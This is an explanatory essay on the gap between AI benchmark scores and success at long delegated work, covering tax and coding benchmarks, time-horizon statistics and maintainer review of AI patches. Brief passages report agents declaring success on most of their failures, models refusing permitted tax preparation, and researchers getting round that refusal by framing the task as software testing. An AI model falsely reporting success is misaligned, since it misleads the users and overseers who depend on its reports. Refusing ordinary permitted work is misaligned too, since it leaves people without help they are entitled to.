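# Why AI benchmark scores do not predict success in long delegated work

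## What benchmark scores and delegated work each measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, programming, law, tax and many other fields. People have also begun to give AI models work that used to go to other people. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one in five workers said AI now handles all or mostly all of some task that they or their team once passed to a coworker or contractor.

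Models that do well on benchmarks do not always do well at long delegated work. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The same month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real staff tasks. The six included the index's two leaders, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

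### Agents, delegation and reliability

Long delegated work usually goes to an agent, an AI model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. It may open files, run code, search the web or fill in a spreadsheet. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together.

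Delegation means giving an agent a task and discretion over how to do it. The definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also requires a transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles, boundaries and intent. Everyday delegation often doesn't meet that definition, as when a user grants access to a folder or a mailbox, types two sentences, and leaves the boundaries vague.

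Capability is what a model can do under test conditions, usually expressed as an average score. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as separate from capability. An average score of 80% can mean that a model solves the same eight tasks out of ten on every run, or that it solves each of the ten on four runs out of five. A user can learn to avoid two tasks that always fail, but failures that could occur on any task are much harder to plan around. Some researchers therefore also report pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task.

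### An afternoon with the tax papers

Suppose a couple in the United States ask an agent to do most of the work on their household's tax file, with roughly the instruction "get our taxes ready for the accountant". Both have salaries, and one also sells prints on the side. They paid for childcare, and they own a flat that they moved out of two years ago. Their papers are in a shared folder, two mailboxes and a shoebox.

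Benchmark items in the same field are much cleaner. Some are tax questions with known answers, such as those in Vals AI's *TaxEval v2*, on which the best model had 80.38% accuracy on September 1, 2026. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) set a larger task, calculating 51 fairly simple federal returns. They divide tax filing into collecting the documents, entering the information and calculating the return, and tested only the calculation. Each model received every input in a structured file, as if someone had already collected and entered everything without a mistake. A program then compared the main lines of the model's return with the correct amounts.

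Bock and colleagues scored the results by partial credit, the share of a task's requirements that the model met (here, lines on the form), and by full completion, the share of tasks in which it met every requirement. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns. Those models are long out of date, but the reasons for the gap still apply. A single wrong figure can make the lines that depend on it wrong, and the tax authority expects the whole return to be correct.

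The couple's afternoon contains several things that a test of pure calculation leaves out:

- Some requirements go unstated. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments from a company that sells data to AI developers, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date lets her exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax. If the sale slips past August 2027, she could lose the exclusion. OpenAI's Astra missed that deadline in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus found it in all five. She had not asked about it, and the couple with the empty flat would probably not ask either.
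- The relevant facts lie scattered among irrelevant ones. Surge AI's assignments have a median of 30 files each. In one of them the client believes that his company works only in Alabama, while a dispatch log shows crews in five states.
- People change their minds. Halfway through, the couple may want to see the return filed separately instead of jointly. Filing status alone affects thousands of later calculations on the main form, by Bock and colleagues' account.
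- Earlier output becomes input. The agent's two o'clock list of business expenses is the source for the four o'clock return, mistakes included. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a research version of this problem: GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment too little room to answer, then treated the resulting failures as a key finding about those models.
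- Errors differ in cost. Under the strict scoring in *TaxCalcBench*, a discrepancy of $3 fails the whole return. The couple would barely notice $3, but a missed deadline on the flat could cost them a great deal.
- Somebody has to check the result. The agent's own report may be a poor guide: in one analysis on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, run by a vendor of office automation, 72% of failures by a version of Opus and 91% of those by a version of Gemini ended with the agent declaring success. Time spent on checking comes out of the time saved.

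Some benchmark designers have started to address these omissions. *TaxBench*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, is based on the premise that a useful tax agent must work out what information is missing as well as apply the rules. In one test, the agent can get certain facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer, which answers just the question asked. The highest accuracy on individual fields was 91.9%, from Claude Fable 5.1, but the highest rate of perfect filings was 64.0%, from Claude Opus 5.5. The leading model passed 10.8% of the time on Surge AI's messier assignments, where an attempt must satisfy at least 95% of the criteria to pass.

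The drop from 80% to 64% to 11% can't be attributed to more realistic tasks alone, because the scores come from different models, graders and pass marks. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in tests that current models fail. The figures do show that no single score measures how good a model is at tax.

Even benchmarks that imitate paid work leave out conversation about the task. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them, with tasks that take people from a couple of hours to several days. In all three, the model receives one fixed prompt, works alone and submits one set of outputs. Nobody clarifies the goal or gives feedback along the way, and the tasks are separate from any company's wider policies and strategy.

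### How an index combines many benchmarks

An aggregate index is even further removed from delegated work, because it is built only from benchmark scores. It does help compare models across years, which is hard to do with raw scores because models soon reach the top of any one benchmark and different models are tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

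Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to the observed scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so a good result on a hard test counts for more than the same result on an easy one. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and reports a 90% interval around each estimate. It then rescales the estimates so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed at 130 and 150.

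Two of the component benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, show how the slope affects expected scores. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index has an expected score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. At 174, where Fable 5.2 is, the equation gives about 91% and more than 99%, so ARC-AGI can hardly distinguish between today's top models.

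Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". The number predicts performance on the component benchmarks. If none of them includes a client who changes her mind, the index gives no direct information about how a model handles one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, uses it to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations in progress. A single number works well for those purposes but is less suited to choosing a model for one household or office.

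One problem is that a single scale hides models' different strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the index's single capability with four, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models, which makes a common order of difficulty doubtful. In *The Epoch Brief* for October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four days later, Surge AI published the condo case, in which Opus got the deadline right all five times and Astra got it wrong all five times. This is only one item, which the publisher picked because it was striking, but it is the only one that matters to the condo's owner. Other composite rankings have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark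 spanning eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering, one of those fields.

### Three claims about the mismatch

People who complain that benchmarks overstate AI may mean that the scores are inflated, that the scores are accurate but measure something other than the work, or that the scores are a fair guide to what the model could do but the user lacks the skill or setup to benefit. They often conflate these claims.

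An inflated score overstates a model's ability even on the kind of task the benchmark tests. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam. Faulty questions and lenient grading can also raise scores, although flaws in a benchmark can lower them too. Epoch's October reviews rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four more. Researchers can test for inflation by writing new questions of the same kind or by having experts regrade the old answers.

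Even if every benchmark were flawless, scores could still measure something other than success in long delegated work. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, takes roughly this position in Epoch AI's 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. His example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. He argues that a model that does well on GPQA can answer similar self-contained questions, but that the benchmark could never show how much a working scientist would gain from the model. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable. In 2020 he would have predicted far larger economic effects from a model that scored 50% on GPQA, and he suspects that long, complex tasks may be hard to turn into benchmarks. An experiment can test whether scores measure something different by keeping the grading sound and changing one feature of the task, such as withholding a fact that the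 agent has to ask for.

There is decent evidence that users and their setups matter too. Bock and colleagues found that models sometimes refused to prepare what looked like a real tax return, so their prompt told the models that they were helping to test tax software. Users who did not know to do this might conclude that the model could not do taxes. Professional evaluators can have similar problems. Brand and Burnham point out that the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, gave models a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. After the organisers improved both, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the setup was not the main obstacle there. The cleanest way to test whether users and setups matter is to keep the same model and give users training or a better scaffold.

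All three claims can be true of the same product. Epoch's staff tasks don't distinguish inflated scores from scores that measure something else, because either would make a poor result likely. They are evidence against blaming the user only to the extent that Epoch's own setup was good.

### The case that the gap is small in software

Some people who follow AI closely have good arguments for doubting that there is much of a gap between benchmark scores and success in autonomous software work. Burnham observes that coding agents seem useful even on jobs that do not obviously resemble benchmark tasks. Software is also well suited to automatic checks, so an agent can often find out during the job whether its code works.

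MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with the evaluation group METR, requires an agent to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run, without access to the source code. Adamczewski says on the podcast that models had rebuilt a text-formatting program whose reference version is about 16,000 lines long. He guesses that an unassisted engineer would need several weeks to do the same, though he calls this estimate extremely speculative. Someone who wants exactly this kind of rebuild can take the benchmark result more or less at face value.

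Some software evaluations report a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. If a user delegates jobs as long as a model's 50% time horizon and half of them fail, that failure rate is consistent with the evaluation.

Hong and colleagues' experience partly supports this view. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones, and the team dropped a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. But the argument depends heavily on the task being clearly defined. In MirrorCode, the original program fully specifies what the new one should do. A customer who wants an app but will know the right one only when she sees it has no such reference, so her project may be more like the couple's tax file than like MirrorCode.

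## Mathematical models of success over long tasks

Length alone can explain part of the mismatch between benchmark scores and success on long tasks, even when the task is perfectly defined. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent has a 99% chance of completing each one correctly, and any failure ruins the result. The agent's chance of finishing the job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent with a 99.9% chance per step would finish about 90% of the time. A benchmark that tests single steps would show a gap of less than one percentage point between the two agents.

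The probabilities of meeting each of a task's requirements also multiply. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it earns 90% partial credit on average but meets all ten in only about 35% of attempts.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that a failure at one point doesn't change the chance of failure elsewhere. Without that assumption, if a task has ten requirements and each is met 90% of the time, the rate of full completion could be anywhere from 0% (every attempt misses exactly one) to 90% (all the failures fall in the same attempts). Real mistakes do cluster. In Bock and colleagues' tax benchmark, 81% of lines were correct and 32% of returns were entirely correct. With independent errors, a return would need to have only five or six lines to be entirely correct about that often, and a federal return has far more.

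### METR's time horizon

Researchers can't easily count the steps in a real task, so they need another measure of length. METR uses the time that a skilled person takes. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* goes roughly like this:

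1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times.
2. It runs the agent on each task six times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's success against the logarithm of human time.
4. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons.

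The curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time, p is the agent's probability of success, and α and β are numbers estimated for each agent. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6. At that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has about a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes.

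A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't treat a set of separate tasks as one long task, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The people it times are new to the project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what an employee who already knows the code could do.

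The tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained and have clear success criteria. A time horizon therefore doesn't directly measure whether an agent given a couple's tax papers would ask about their empty flat. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to find relevant information themselves. METR also found that, in some domains, the time a task takes humans predicts agents' success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much.

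### Few long tasks and wide intervals

Estimates for the best models depend on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post on the 2025 results, counted 14 tasks that would take a person between one and four hours, the range that then included the leading models' horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on around 60% of tasks in the one-to-two-hour range, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

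METR reports wide confidence intervals for its time horizons. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, but the upper bound is still about four times the lower. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

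The new suite soon became too easy for later models. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR employee said the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could accurately measure. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and found continued exponential growth in some capabilities.

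More long tasks would not remove every source of error, because the human times are also uncertain. METR's average times leave out people's failed attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

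The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. I would put little weight on small differences between models' horizons, but the uncertainty intervals are narrow enough to distinguish a ten-minute horizon from a ten-hour one.

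### The half-life model

Horizons at 50% and 80% don't settle how success falls with length in general. The simplest proposal comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He borrows the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. Ord supposed that this rate stays constant for every minute of human time. Success then decays exponentially, like a radioactive isotope:

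p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The horizon for success probability p is the half-life multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5), a factor of 0.32 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. Someone who needs near-certainty can delegate only very short tasks, even to an agent with a long 50% horizon.

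Ord compared the curves by eye and judged that his fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer number to estimate. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Measured curves of success against task length are flatter than the half-life model predicts. The model's constant hazard makes 80% horizons about a third as long as 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be only a quarter to a sixth as long. According to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Human results depart from the model even more. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks,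 which under a constant hazard implies about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by fits of the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long tasks can be before success drops off. A shape of 1 gives the half-life model again, a shape below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on, and a shape above 1 means that it rises. The fitted shapes were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% point, as these calculations for an agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon show:

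| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.6 | 2.0 hours | 3 minutes | 35% |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but they can differ more than the table suggests. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 80% horizon may also be unreliable, since it moves by about a factor of ten when Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

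### Mixed tasks can look like a falling hazard

The hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. A falling hazard therefore does not show that an agent that has survived the first hour has become more reliable and will probably finish.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with an agent half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. Average success is 73% at one hour. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard that gave the same 73%, success would fall to 8% at eight hours. The actual average is 36%, because nearly all the successes at eight hours are on easy tasks. The average hazard falls with length only because fewer of the remaining successes are on hard tasks.

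Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve of METR's type could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, provided its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Such a curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises. GPT-5's ratio is about 0.18, so its curve can't show that the agent's hazard falls as it works.

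Repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ a lot in how often a model succeeds at them. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at all the sets of repeated runs by one AI model on one task. In 83% of these sets, every run had the same result. That figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on the model and the task's length.

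### What averages hide

This is where pass^k, the chance of succeeding k times out of k, becomes useful. Consider three agents that each average 90%:

- The first succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.
- The second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its pass^8 is 58%, the average of 100% and 0.8^8.
- The third always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. Its pass^8 is 90%.

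Agents with the same average score can differ greatly in their usefulness to someone who needs the same report every week. Raising a 90% average to the eighth power gives 43% regardless of how the failures are spread across tasks, so evaluators have to calculate pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, separately for each task. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Five successes in six runs give a pass^2 of 10/15, or 67%. Six runs are too few to estimate pass^8 this way.

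Repeated runs can also test the half-life model without assuming that all tasks are equally hard. If the hazard is constant, succeeding four times in a row on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a comparable four-hour task. The task length at which an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. In fits by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Making a task about 2.3 times longer therefore lowered the chance of success as much as requiring four successes in a row on the original task.

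So a long task is harder than a string of short ones, the opposite of what the falling Weibull hazard seemed to imply. The hazard may rise as an agent works, or the individual steps of long tasks may be harder from the start. Zhao's analysis of METR's data found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks, and found signs of a rising one for some leading models. When he used only tasks with measured human times, those signs disappeared in the newer of METR's two datasets but persisted for three of the five leading models in the older one. He also shows that records of whether each task succeeded usually can't separate the two explanations, whatever statistical method is used, so telling them apart requires examining what happened during the runs.

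### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

Within a run, steps may not be independent, which can raise or lower the chance of success. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes keeps them from compounding. If it errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues saw in the transcripts that newer models were much more likely than GPT-4 to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But to repair a mistake, an agent needs some sign that something is wrong, such as a failing software test, and a missed tax deadline may not produce one.

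In the other direction, an agent's mistakes may make further mistakes more likely, because its context, the text it can read as it works, includes its own earlier output. This effect is known as self-conditioning. Zhao cites Sinha and colleagues, among others, for controlled experiments on what happens within long tasks.

Suppose self-conditioning raises an agent's error rate from 1% of steps while its context is clean to 5% once the context contains a mistake. Over 100 steps, its chance of a flawless run is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the average number of errors rises from 1 without self-conditioning to about 2.5 with it. A benchmark that counts only flawless runs would give the same score in both cases, although the person repairing the agent's work would have more errors to fix on average in the second.

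Zhao also tested directly whether a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got all 24 of those steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in 573 of 800 long runs.

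Most of this loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a later experiment, lengthening the lists while asking for the same 24 answers lowered success by 11.5 percentage points, even though it added only 144 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps. The half-life model does not account for this effect because it treats the first hour of an eight-hour task as no harder than a one-hour task.

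The hazard was not constant within the long runs either. If each chain had a constant hazard, the success rate over 48 steps would be the square of the rate over the first 24. In the first experiment, the actual rate was about 50 percentage points lower. These were small models doing synthetic arithmetic, so the effect sizes may not carry over to agents with tools, but the results show that compounding can reduce success much more than the simple formula predicts.

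Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct 24th value. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per block of six steps, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task. Breaking up a long job can therefore restore short-task reliability, but only if somebody has checked the halfway result.

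## Expert review of answers that passed automated tests

A success rate depends on what counts as success. In METR's time-horizon tasks, as in most software benchmarks, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. People who delegate programming usually have a higher standard, because they have to maintain the code. To measure the difference, researchers have asked experienced programmers to review code that had passed the tests.

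### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

Much of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from an issue (a public report of a bug or missing feature) that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of code changes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass unless the patch has broken something those tests cover. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

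The tests in SWE-bench Verified check behaviour, so a patch can pass them while duplicating existing code, ignoring the project's conventions or lacking documentation. Brand and Denain (2025) warn in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, that a patch can also contain bugs the tests don't cover. The benchmark's tasks are mostly small too. Annotators estimated that an engineer who knew the code could complete 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour.

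*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes code that works but that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would turn down. The task was to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, so no test of the program's current output would catch the flaw. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place.

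### METR's two comparisons

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated scoring with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without further changes.

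Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each patch mergeable, about a third of the time the task had originally taken. Four patches are too few to establish a merge rate. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR had put little effort into improving the agent's setup.

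In March 2026 METR published a larger study, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or an AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

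Unlike in normal review, the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made this review more lenient toward the AI patches than the 2025 review.

Maintainers don't always agree about what good code is, or even with their own project's past decisions. To measure this, METR had maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a model with a raw merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

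After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR estimates that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjusted figure depends on a fair human baseline, but METR concedes that some maintainers may have recognised the old human patches, which could have raised the 68% baseline and made the adjusted gap look too large.

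Some rejections were for code quality, such as bad style or a failure to follow the project's standards. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model in ways that automated scores alone would not have shown. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the adjusted merge rate barely rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

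The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest answers, so the study doesn't show whether the project or just that maintainer has stricter standards.

The choice of grader also greatly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes with the automated grader and about 8 minutes when maintainers did the grading. Both numbers are imprecise because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate.

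Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no chance to revise after feedback, whereas human contributors usually go through a few rounds of comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Trials in which people give feedback are a better guide to how much of the gap a few comments would close.

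The study provides strong evidence of a gap between automated scores and adjusted merge rates for the models it tested, but very little evidence on whether that gap was growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

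### Newer models and cheaper reviewers

Later benchmarks showed a similar gap in models from mid-2026. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks, but both passed the tests and met code quality standards on only 34.7%. Snorkel, the company behind the benchmark, used a panel of two language models to judge quality.

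FrontierCode is closer to METR's method because maintainers of 36 projects helped write its tasks and grading criteria. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The benchmark's publisher, Cognition, sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark's next version "Not enough info", and Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

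Expert review is slow and expensive, so evaluators would like models to do more of it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three model judges on SWE-bench Verified patches from 35 agents. For the median agent, the judges accepted 40% to 66% of the patches that had failed the tests, depending on the judge. Some of these patches may have been correct, since tests can be wrong. But the judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger agents, even when the study compared agents on the same tasks. An evaluator who relied on such a judge could overestimate how much agents were improving.

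Approval by a human maintainer isn't conclusive either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of needing fixes later were 1.62 times as high for merged agent code as for merged human code.

### Tests that reject good work

Automated scores can be too low as well as too high. Brand and Denain examined 40 SWE-bench Verified problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

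OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which means that at least 16% of the full benchmark is flawed.

The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one particular implementation. One issue is a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working patch that calls its function something else fails. Other tests check for things that aren't in the issue. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark's tests cover all three even though its description covers only one.

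METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption, finding that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. But if OpenAI's audit is closer to the truth, some of the failed patches deserved to be merged, and the gap between maintainers and tests is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

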